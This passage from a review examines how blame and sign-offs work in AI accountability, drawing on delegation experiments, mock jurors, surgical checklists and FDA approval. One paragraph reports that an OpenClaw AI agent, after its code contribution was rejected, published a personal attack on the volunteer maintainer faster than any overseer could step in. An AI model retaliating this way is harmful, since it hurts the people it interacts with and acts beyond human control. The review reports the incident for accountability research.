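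Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that receivers assign responsibility according to how much each player raised the chance of the bad outcome. Suppose receivers expect a 30 percent chance of an unfair split at the start and a 40 percent chance once the decider delegates. If the deputy then chooses the unfair split, the decider has added 10 percentage points and the deputy 60, so the deputy bears six-sevenths of the responsibility. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal payoffs or on the players' intentions. It also implies that delegating to someone whom everybody expects to be unfair gives little protection. A developer that hired an auditor who approved everything would likewise get little protection if the public knew the auditor's record.

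Using an intermediary had different effects in two related games. In a game by Coffman (2011), which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, a player could take an intermediary's money, leaving the intermediary nothing to share with a recipient. Observers punished this less than keeping the money directly, even though the intermediary had no real choice. But in *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott found that using a spokesperson, who only announced the split the decision maker had chosen, could backfire. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for unfair splits. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how spokespersons delivered the news.

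### Voters and public services

Receivers in these games know exactly who did what, but voters often know little about who runs a service. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly damaged roads in an invented town whose elected politicians paid for street maintenance out of taxes. A quarter were told nothing about who ran the service. Each of the others read that the politicians managed it themselves, had delegated it to a unit inside the council, or had contracted it out to a private firm. Everyone then rated how much the politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100.

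Blame averaged 75.4 among people who knew nothing about the arrangements and 80.6 among those who thought the politicians were in charge. The council unit lowered blame from 80.6 by 4.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 7.8), to 76.4. The private firm lowered it to 77.9, which was not a statistically significant change. None of the arrangements produced less blame than telling people nothing about them. All these effects are small, and people still blamed the politicians under every arrangement.

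The difference between the reductions in blame for a council unit and for a contractor was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that voters accept one as an excuse but not the other. With 250 people in each group, the true effect of contracting could have been anything from a reduction of about 6 points to an increase of about 1. *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, adding samples from Hong Kong and South Korea. It found that contracting out reduced blame, though the effects were typically weaker in East Asia. The larger sample may explain the different result, but attitudes to private contractors also vary between places and over time.

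### Following and ignoring advice

An advisory review leaves the decision with the developer, so experiments on advice resemble it more than experiments on delegation do. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let evaluators pay to punish real people who had acted selfishly after advice from an AI system, advice from a person, or no advice. Evaluators were more lenient towards people who had followed selfish advice than towards those who had received no advice, and harsher towards people who had ignored advice to be generous. They held people more responsible for following an AI system's advice than for following a person's, but did not punish them differently. If this carries over to AI safety, a developer that releases a model against an institute's warning would attract more blame than if it had never asked for the institute's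 advice.

Advice seems to protect public officials less from blame. Legal scholars had worried that officials would be blamed less if they followed an algorithm and more if they overruled it. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested this on two American samples totaling about 2,800 people. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge had followed or rejected a recommendation from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

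Respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than a judge who decided alone, by 9 percent of the scale, and a judge who overruled it more by 6 percent. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. In a second experiment with 1,423 people, neither difference was significant. The researchers propose that some people regard following an algorithm as a failure to do the judge's job, but warn that their evidence for this is not very robust.

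The two studies differ in ways that could explain why advice excused people in one but not the other. A judge's job is to exercise judgement, while Leib's decision makers were private individuals with money to gain. Leib's evaluators also paid to punish, whereas Ozer's respondents only gave a rating. A minister or the head of an AI institute is more like the judge.

Officials may still act as though advice protects them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expected some of the blame to fall on the recommendation if a release went wrong. They may also have found it informative. If Albright is right, people can design or use a procedure to avoid blame even if it won't reduce how much the public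 blames them, and experiments on the public would not reveal that they do this.

### Delegating to a machine

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared human and machine delegates. At a German university, 149 subjects solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's bonus. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the participants did. The person affected could then raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to four euros.

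When the bonus was lost, people were still generous on average. In the machine group, choosers who had failed by themselves received 0.85 euros and those whose machine had failed received 1.30, a significant difference. In the group with human delegates, the figures were 0.73 and 0.83, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper concludes that machines, unlike human delegates, help people evade punishment. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the gap was only about 35 cents larger with machines than with human delegates, and finding a significant gap in one group but not in the other doesn't establish that the two gaps differ.

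Delegating to a human protected people from blame well in Zurich but not in Germany, probably because the tasks differed. The Zurich delegates knowingly took money from receivers, who could punish them for it. The German delegates made honest mistakes on puzzles, and only the person who had relied on them could lose pay. An AI auditor who misses a flaw is more like the German delegates, unless the public suspects that the auditor was paid to miss it.

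Subjects did not take much advantage of the machine. Fifty-six percent delegated to it and 46 percent to a human, a difference that was not significant. People may respond more strongly when a machine can do something dishonest for them. In experiments that Leib and colleagues summarise, participants lied more for profit when they delegated to an AI system than when they decided for themselves, especially if they could give it a goal rather than explicit rules. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* proposes that delegation makes people more comfortable with dishonesty, since people who would profit from a lie often hold back to avoid seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest. Delegation could then increase harm even if it misled no one else about who was responsible.

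### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite problem, that people will blame the nearest human operator for what a machine did. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the passengers, whereas in a moral crumple zone a person takes the blame and so protects the machine and its makers. The safety driver in the Uber crash is a likely example. As the subtitle of Elish's 2019 paper, *Cautionary Tales in Human-Robot Interaction*, suggests, the concept rests on case histories. These can show that the pattern occurs, but because they were chosen to illustrate it, they can't show how common it is.

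The closest experimental evidence comes from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). In four studies with about 1,800 participants in total, people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Nothing indicated which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants rated a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person. They did this even when they imagined being the human member. Participants also saw the AI system as less autonomous, and so less able to have acted otherwise.

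These studies were not preregistered, and all of them used bank loans. They also don't include an operator with little real control, which is what makes Elish's cases seem unjust. Participants who didn't know who controlled what might reasonably assume that the human was in charge. People seem to use information about who did what when they have it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second decided to do it by hacking banks. Participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI.

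Other results conflict with the crumple zone idea. Feier and colleagues cite earlier research in which people blamed humans who monitored an AI system less than humans who worked without one. Perhaps a monitor seems further from the decision than a teammate does. This suggests that an AI sign-off rule that calls an employee the "final decision maker" could bring that person more blame than one that calls them a monitor, even if the work and the time allowed for it are identical.

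### Mock jurors and the AI system's share of fault

An AI system can't pay damages, so a jury that blames one has to reassign that fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this reassignment in a preregistered experiment with 199 Americans, who each judged two of four invented accidents: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a company's data. These mock jurors first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that put the system into service). The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. In a third phase, the jurors learned how the law turns fault into money and gave a final verdict.

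At first, 36 percent of jurors assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one accident. They did so in a quarter of all verdicts, mostly in the two accidents where the deployer had contributed to the harm. Jurors who saw everyday AI systems as more humanlike were hardly more likely to blame the AI system.

Three jurors began with the same verdict on the leaked manuscript and revised it in different ways:

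| Verdict | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | none |
| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | none |
| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | none |

Juror A gave all of the system's fault to the deployer. Juror B scaled up the other three shares in proportion. Juror C reduced the deployer's share and divided the difference, along with the system's fault, between the victim and the user. If the loss was $100,000 and each party paid only for its own share, the deployer would owe $55,000 under juror A's verdict and $30,000 under juror C's. The victim could recover at most $90,000 under juror A's verdict and $75,000 under juror C's, and less if the user had no money.

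The researchers use the term "blame leakage" for fault that goes to the user or the victim. Measured against juror A's approach, it occurred in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI system (73 percent), with fault going to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. Measured against juror B's approach, it occurred in 26 of 95 verdicts (27 percent), with fault going to the user alone in 13, the victim alone in 10 and both in 3.

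The higher figure assumes that a deployer should answer for everything its system does, as an employer answers for an employee. The lower figure follows the usual practice of American courts when a defendant can't pay, which is to divide that defendant's share among the others in proportion to their fault. Both figures count the verdicts in which any fault leaked, not how much leaked. The study had no comparison group that simply divided the fault twice, so some of the changes may just be second thoughts. The accidents also didn't include a regulator, an auditor or an officer who had signed off on the system, any of whom might have been assigned part of the fault.

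The third phase tested liability cutoffs, where a small change in the share of fault makes a large difference in money. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. In a milder version, this applies only if the victim bears at least 50 percent of the fault. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, while a modified version allows this only against a defendant with at least 51 percent of the fault. A juror who felt sorry for the victim could therefore adjust the fault percentages to get the victim paid.

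Only 10 of the 258 verdicts given under one of these rules crossed the cutoff, nine of them in the victim's favour. In a group that learned only rules without cutoffs, 3 of 131 did. None of the four rules had a significant effect by itself. Together they raised the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the cutoff by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One juror cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent while giving almost the same reasons. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10 to 51 percent after assuming a promise about data security that the story didn't mention. None of the jurors who explained their changes mentioned the rule or the money.

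Nguyen and colleagues infer that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay. That is a little too confident, because their estimate for the 51 percent rule is compatible with an effect of up to 15 points. They also cite Best and Donohue's study of real juries, which were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 percent of the fault where doing so would bar any payment. Real cases involve actual victims and juries that deliberate, but places with different rules may also differ in other ways. The experiment avoids that problem by assigning the rules at random, but its participants decided alone about fictional people.

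The researchers propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect from the deployer even if jurors had shifted the AI system's fault to a user with no money. The rule would not help in the 23 verdicts where jurors shifted that fault only to the victim. The researchers also expect the rule to make AI companies invest more in preventing harm. This is plausible, but their experiment measured verdicts and did not test how companies would respond.

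## Studies of whether sign-offs improve decisions

Courts and voters assign blame after harm has occurred, but a sign-off should affect the decision itself, because someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to take care over it. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer only for the result. In the hospital case, process accountability might mean that the company's board asks the head of safety which attacks the testers had tried and why one success in two hundred seemed tolerable. Under outcome accountability, the board might ignore the tests and cut the head of safety's bonus whenever criminals misused a model.

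### Answering for the method or for the result

When accidents are rare, results are weak evidence of how careful someone was. Suppose a careful head of safety runs a 1 percent risk of a serious accident with each release and a careless one runs a 3 percent risk. Over ten releases, the careful one has a 90 percent chance of avoiding any accident and the careless one has a 74 percent chance. A board that initially thought it equally likely that it had hired either one would, after ten releases without an accident, be only 55 percent confident that it had hired the careful one. The board would learn more by asking about methods, as long as it knew what good testing looked like. If it knew only that a report should exist, it would end up rewarding the head of safety for producing one, however poor the testing was.

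Accountability can also make judgement worse. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed an extensive literature to find out when accountability weakens people's biases, strengthens them or has no effect. Hall (2015) cites their review as evidence that it can weaken or strengthen biases, and lists harms that other researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

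*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experimental research emphasising the benefits of process accountability, but also points out blind spots in that research. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) disputes the view that process accountability is always better. In forecasting research, people who had to justify their process shared knowledge more effectively, which made others more accurate. Forecasters who answered for both process and results were more accurate than those who answered for process alone, and shared knowledge better than those who answered for results alone.

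Combining outcome and process accountability therefore looks best where people get results often enough to learn from them. Forecasters soon find out whether they were right, but someone who signs off on AI models may not see a serious accident for years and may never learn which refusals were mistakes, so they would have to be judged mainly on the process they followed. This would work badly if the approved process were out of date, since a tester who must justify each step has little reason to try an attack that the procedure doesn't mention.

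The effect of a sign-off also depends on whom the signer answers to. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy among staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could encourage them to favour whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. The electricity regulators Leaver studied had a similar problem, because most complaints came from the companies. A head of safety who signs for a chief executive impatient to launch may produce a different assessment from one who signs for a regulator, even with the same form and the same tests.

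### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of required checks in surgery, where researchers could count deaths. They introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO) at eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team stops before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. At these points, its members confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the number of sponges. They vouch for each step in front of colleagues rather than by signing a document, so the study tests sign-offs in a loose sense.

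The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5 percent before the checklist to 0.8 percent afterwards, and the share with any major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. The researchers also recorded whether staff carried out six basic safety measures. Staff performed all six for 34 percent of patients before the checklist and 57 percent afterwards.

At one of the poorer hospitals, the checklist could plausibly have reduced infections by getting more patients their antibiotics at the right time. The share who received them on time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. At one hospital in a rich country, staff already carried out all six measures for 94 percent of patients, and that rate did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Perhaps team members talked to each other more, which was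 one of the checklist's aims.

Surgical teams in the checklist study may have worked harder because they knew they were being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that the improvement did not depend on having an observer in the operating room, but they accepted that they could not easily separate this effect from the checklist's own. They had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, but they kept the study under a year to limit the influence of any general improvement in surgery.

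### Ontario's reporting requirement

Ontario came closer to a formal sign-off. From July 2010, the province required hospitals to report publicly the share of operations in which they had used a checklist. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically determined whether the team had completed it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at each hospital during two three-month periods, one ending three months before the hospital adopted its checklist and the other starting three months after.

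| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, for both | No, for either |

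The Ontario figures, which adjust for differences between patients, rule out anything like a halving of deaths, but the checklist may still have saved some lives. The best estimate was a 9 percent reduction in the odds of death, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. For the roughly 106,000 operations in the second period, that range is equivalent to between about 150 fewer deaths and about 20 more. A requirement that takes a few minutes per operation would be well worth having if it prevented close to 150 deaths.

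The two studies' findings on deaths also differ less than the headline figures suggest. In the four hospitals in rich countries that Haynes and colleagues studied, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The difference in complications is harder to explain. In the same four hospitals, the complication rate fell from 10.3 to 7.1 percent, while in Ontario it barely changed.

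### Was it the checklist or the way hospitals used it?

Urbach, Dimick and colleagues debated the checklist in the BMJ in 2019 (*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*). Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande defended it, objecting that the Ontario study measured the checklist's effects too soon and included many minor operations that hardly anyone dies from. The second objection is fair, since about 61 percent of the Ontario operations were outpatient procedures. But deaths among inpatients did not fall significantly either (from 1.71 to 1.58 percent), and Urbach and colleagues got similar results when they tried longer and shorter periods.

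Haynes and Gawande mainly argued that a checklist works only if hospitals introduce it properly. Ontario did not require formal team training before public reporting began, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort. In England, where the health service also ordered early adoption without much support, Haynes and Gawande report very high rates of documentation but patchy clinically meaningful use. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures.

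Data from a Dutch hospital give only weak support to the argument about implementation. After the hospital made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it for only 39 percent of operations. Compared with the period before, the odds of death were 77 percent lower among those patients, but 57 percent higher among patients for whom staff did not complete it. Failing to complete the checklist is very unlikely to have raised the odds of death above their earlier level, so the two groups of patients must have differed in other ways. For example, a team rushing to save someone who is bleeding to death may skip the checklist, and that patient is more likely to die with or without it.

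Urbach and Justin Dimick made the same complaint about South Carolina. There was no effect on deaths across the state as a whole, but deaths fell by 22 percent in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training. Those hospitals might have improved anyway. Haynes and Gawande largely conceded this, but replied that even motivated teams need tools.

Supporters of surgical checklists have their best evidence from Scotland, where the programme covered the whole country. They put the fall in deaths after surgery there at 39 percent, while *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, gives 36.6 percent. The death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before hospitals began introducing the checklist and by 0.069 points a year during its introduction. Patients who did not have surgery saw no such improvement,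 so better hospital care in general is an unlikely explanation. However, the checklist was only part of a national safety programme, and the comparison can't separate its effect from the rest of the programme's.

Only one randomised trial had appeared by the time of the debate, and it covered two hospitals. It found fewer complications with the checklist but no significant reduction in deaths. Critics objected that staff knew which group each patient was in, and that the researchers left out patients whose teams had not complied.

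On balance, the evidence suggests that a check can reduce harm when a team has trained for it and uses it to prompt discussion, and that requiring the team to report that it completed the check adds much less. This matters for AI sign-offs because legislators can require a signature more easily than they can require the conversation that should come before it.

### When staff tick the box anyway

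Interviews with hospital staff help explain how reported compliance could be nearly perfect while outcomes hardly changed. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 29 nurses, 13 surgeons and 9 anaesthetists across eight Canadian provinces in 2011. Most said teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently, and several said staff marked it complete when it was not. Surgeons were sometimes out of the room, and people left before the final review. Some hospitals had rewritten the list to suit their existing routines, which removed the moments when the whole team was meant to talk.

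A surgeon at an Ontario teaching hospital said nurses tended to mark the list complete because "otherwise the manager will say how come this case went ahead". If that is right, the tick protected the nurse from an awkward question without making the patient any safer. Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell's account of institutional risk would predict this.

The quotation is still weak evidence of motive. The surgeon was describing nurses' motives rather than surgeons', and a busy nurse might tick the box out of habit or because the team had done most of the checks. Staff accounts are better evidence of what happened, because people have little to gain by falsely saying that their own department keeps inaccurate records. But Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed 51 of the 913 people they invited, and those with complaints may have been more willing to talk. The interviews show that false ticks occurred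 in some hospitals, but not how common they were.

Staff also described benefits, including fewer mislabelled specimens and better use of antibiotics, so the same form could help one team and only protect another from blame. A surgeon pointed out that the record did not show whether anyone had asked about each item or who had been present. An AI sign-off would be harder to fake if it had to include the test results and the names of people who had disagreed, because a second team could then check it. This extra detail would also give a hostile lawyer more material to use, which might make staff reluctant to write down their doubts.

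### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people gave more truthful information on a form if they signed a declaration at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Governments tried to use the finding. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), which all five original researchers co-wrote, reported six studies with 5,794 participants and found no such effect. One of the six closely repeated an original experiment with about twelve times as many people.

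In 2021, the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated data in the 2012 paper's field experiment on the mileage customers reported to a car insurer. In the data, as many customers had driven 500 miles as 10,000 or 40,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. This pattern is typical of a random number generator, not of real drivers. Nobody could tell from the data who had fabricated them. The journal retracted the paper on September 13, 2021, according to a note in *Living #100* by Mazar (2023), one of the paper's authors.

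The failed replications concern where people sign, and Kristal and colleagues say these results leave open whether signing is better than not signing. Evidence on honesty oaths is more encouraging. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025), 21,506 British and American participants played an online tax game for money, some of them after taking one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. Neither experts nor laypeople predicted which oaths would work best, so drafters should probably test the wording of a declaration before putting it into law.

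However, an oath can only discourage lying. The players knew what they owed, but a head of safety may sincerely believe that a model is safe and be wrong, in which case an honest signature would not protect against a bad test. Signatures also matter more when backed by penalties, as they are for executives who certify matters at banks and listed companies.

### AI professionals on who can answer for a system

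A sign-off also assumes that the person who signs understands the system and can stop it. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the mock-juror study, examines when this assumption fails. It draws on 15 earlier papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals, of whom 13 worked on technical, 7 on legal and 7 on social aspects of AI. The interviewees were recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts and averaged six years' experience with AI.

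Several of the conditions the researchers identify would undermine a human overseer. An AI system may act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to follow. Overseers may defer to it instead of judging for themselves (automation bias). Someone may also be formally in charge but have no authority to intervene, which the researchers call nominal responsibility. That person could easily become a moral crumple zone. Having them sign a release document would make it clearer whom to blame but wouldn't give anyone more control over the system.

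The researchers applied their framework to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. After a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected an OpenClaw agent's contribution, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the volunteer, faster than any human overseer could have stepped in. The person running the agent remained unidentified for over a week. A rule requiring an operator's sign-off would have helped little until somebody found the operator. OpenClaw met 17 of the framework's 20 conditions, but the researchers chose it partly because of this incident and acknowledge that such an autonomous system may be an unusually bad case.

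Both the papers and the interviewees described blame deflection, in which companies use disclaimers, terms of service or product design to push responsibility onto users, other firms or the AI system itself. An engineer compared AI developers to an aircraft maker that blames a supplier's part. A researcher who studies AI auditing said that start-ups "do not really care" because they know their mistakes are hard to notice. Both were talking about other people's reasons. The team collected the interviews for a broader project on AI accountability, so it did not design the questions to probe every condition in the framework. One researcher coded all the transcripts, though the others reviewed the results. The number of passages in a category measures how much material supports it, not how many companies behave that way.

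Twenty interview passages were about how people who build or run AI systems often don't know that professional standards for accountability exist, compared with 13 about blame deflection. None of the 15 papers had raised this lack of awareness. An engineer who has never heard of a standard may leave the same gaps in the record as one who ignores it to avoid responsibility. Asking them would not reliably tell them apart, because the second engineer could also claim ignorance. Better evidence of motive would come from watching whether people in the same job behave differently once the law changes who takes the blame.

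## Evidence from drug and device approval

Drug regulation allows this kind of comparison because the US Congress changed the penalties facing FDA reviewers in 1992. Economists have also estimated what approval does for patients, and American courts have decided whether approval protects manufacturers from lawsuits.

### Visible injuries and invisible delays

Before asking the FDA to approve a drug, a company usually tests it in people for five to ten years. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that about 90 percent of drugs that enter human trials are never approved. The application can run to 100,000 pages. FDA reviewers decide whether the trials justify selling the drug, and they also set its dose, approved uses and warnings. The agency receives 100 to 150 applications a year and approves about 60 percent of them. Its mistaken refusals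 are harder to see than its mistaken approvals, because when patients die waiting for a good drug, the cause of death is an illness they already had.

Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide was unusual because the thousands of children born with malformed limbs in West Germany, Britain and elsewhere showed Americans what approval would have led to. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962. That October, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Proof of effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, since it worked well as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been campaigning against overpriced and useless drugs for years, so the scandal better explains the law's timing than its requirements. According to the Harvard Gazette (2008), the FDA once approved most drugs within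 a few months, but approvals slowed as it added review steps after thalidomide and other failures.

AIDS activists then drew public attention to delay as well. By the late 1980s, people with AIDS knew which experimental drugs they wanted and that the FDA was holding them up. In October 1988, the activist group ACT UP blockaded the agency's headquarters outside Washington. The FDA created faster routes to approval, and from 1992 it could approve drugs for serious diseases based on early indicators, such as immune-cell counts, without waiting for survival data. The same year, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

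This history fits the earlier model of a regulator that approves more when the people who lose from a refusal can complain. However, the fees also paid for more reviewers, which would have shortened reviews even if nobody had blamed the agency.

### Fewer new drugs after 1962

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against strict approval in 1973. He counted about 40 drugs with a new active ingredient reaching the American market each year in the decade before the 1962 amendments, and about 16 a year afterwards. A statistical model based on the size of the drug market before 1962 predicted no such fall. Peltzman then used the prices and sales of new drugs that did reach the market to estimate what the missing ones would have been worth to patients. The law would have offset some of this loss if it kept out drugs that doctors would have tried and abandoned, but he found little sign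 of such a benefit. He estimated that the net loss was comparable to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all American drug spending.

Critics objected that the number of new drugs had started to fall before Congress acted, and that thalidomide would have made companies more careful under any law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas later compared the United States with Britain, which was slower to demand proof of effectiveness. The number of new drugs per dollar of research spending also fell in Britain, but less steeply. The law therefore probably caused only part of the American decline.

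A more basic problem is that Peltzman valued drugs by what doctors prescribed. If doctors can't tell a useless drug from a good one, they will keep prescribing it, and its sales will look like a benefit to patients. Trials are meant to give doctors the information they lack, so a fair test of the law has to measure what that information is worth.

### Coronary stents in America and Europe

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compares US and EU regulation of coronary stents, the mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. Congress put the FDA in charge of medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive, had injured several thousand women. The European Union adopted a lighter system in 1993 because it wanted to avoid another slow negotiation over common rules. Private organisations called notified bodies approve devices in the EU,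 and manufacturers can choose which one to use. Both systems check that a stent is safe, but the FDA also requires evidence that it works, usually from a large randomised trial.

The researchers collected monthly prices and quantities from 372 American and 416 European hospitals between 2004 and 2013, along with the results of clinical trials.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents with a published trial before sale | 86% | 20% |
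| Median number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median time in trials | 28 months | 19 months |
| Average number of stents on the market | 11 | 39 |
| Total number of stents sold, 2004–2013 | 21 | 109 |

European doctors had far more stents to choose from than American doctors, and they got the models eventually sold in both markets an average of 10 months sooner. Many of the extra models mattered little, since the 81 percent of European models that were never sold in America made up only 23 percent of the stents European doctors used.

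Grennan and Town tested whether doctors learned from American trials by comparing two groups of stents already on sale in Europe, one that manufacturers were putting through the trials and one that they were not. The stents in trials were better on average from the start, but doctors were about equally uncertain about both groups. As the trials went on, European use of the stents in trials rose and became steadier, which suggests that doctors were learning from the results. Use of the other stents showed neither change. Doctors learned practically nothing from ordinary experience with a stent, probably because nobody systematically collected data linking each stent to the patient's outcome.

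The researchers then built a model that weighs this information against the delay and cost of trials. The best policy required 16 or 17 months more testing than Europe did, which was statistically indistinguishable from American practice. If Europe had adopted the longer trials, the combined gains of patients and manufacturers would have risen by 4 to 6 percent, or by only 1 to 3 percent once the model allowed for what European doctors already learned from American trials. If America had cut its testing to the European level, gains in Europe would have fallen by 6.4 percent.

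This is good evidence that a compulsory review can be worth the delay it causes. It goes against Peltzman's conclusion, although it concerns a different product and period. The benefit comes from information about which stent to use. Grennan and Town inferred the value of that information mainly from doctors' choices and checked those against trial results, but they did not count lives saved. Because both systems require proof of safety, comparing them can't show what a safety check is worth. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, considers the value of intensive review less clear for lower-risk and mature technologies.

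The stent result does not fit the idea that the regulator tests too much because it fears blame for visible injuries. An agency seeking a reputation for expert judgement might well choose something close to the best policy, but so might one that simply did its job well. The FDA did defend its reputation in the wider argument over devices. When the Boston Consulting Group reported no difference in recalls between the US and Europe for devices sold in both, the agency answered with a case study of 12 devices that Europe had approved and it had not, four of which had caused significant harm. The agency picked those cases, so they don't show how often its caution prevents harm.

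### One threshold for every disease

A worthless drug can pass a clinical trial by chance, and the usual standard limits the probability of this to 2.5 percent. Montazerhodjat and Lo examined whether that limit makes sense for every disease in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015; published in 2019 with Leah Isakov as third author). They used estimates of the burden of disease in the United States to weigh the harm of approving a worthless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, and calculated the threshold that would minimise the total expected harm.

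For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the best threshold in the 2015 version was 27.9 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the standard 2.5 percent was too lax.

The 27.9 percent threshold for pancreatic cancer is easier to defend than it may seem, because it would also let through more effective drugs. Suppose a trial is large enough that an effective drug has an 80 percent chance of passing at the usual threshold. At 27.9 percent, the same trial would pass about 99 percent of effective drugs. Among 100 worthless drugs and 100 effective ones, the looser standard would let through about 25 more worthless drugs and 19 more effective ones. That trade is attractive if patients will otherwise die soon and the side effects are tolerable, but bad if the condition is mild or worthless drugs greatly outnumber effective ones.

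Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the FDA is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Fear of blame for false approvals should make a regulator too strict across the board, so the pattern looks more like the effect of applying one convention to very different diseases. A fixed convention still appeals to an official who wants to avoid blame, because it is easier to defend than a judgement about how much a pancreatic cancer patient's remaining months are worth. The FDA is flexible in other ways, such as accepting early indicators of benefit.

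The FDA has recently become more open to Bayesian methods, which can combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. Its draft guidance covers using them as the main basis for judging whether a drug is safe and effective. But the first way it proposes to set the standard for success is to match the usual false-positive rate, as a commentator noted in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

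### Approvals just before a deadline

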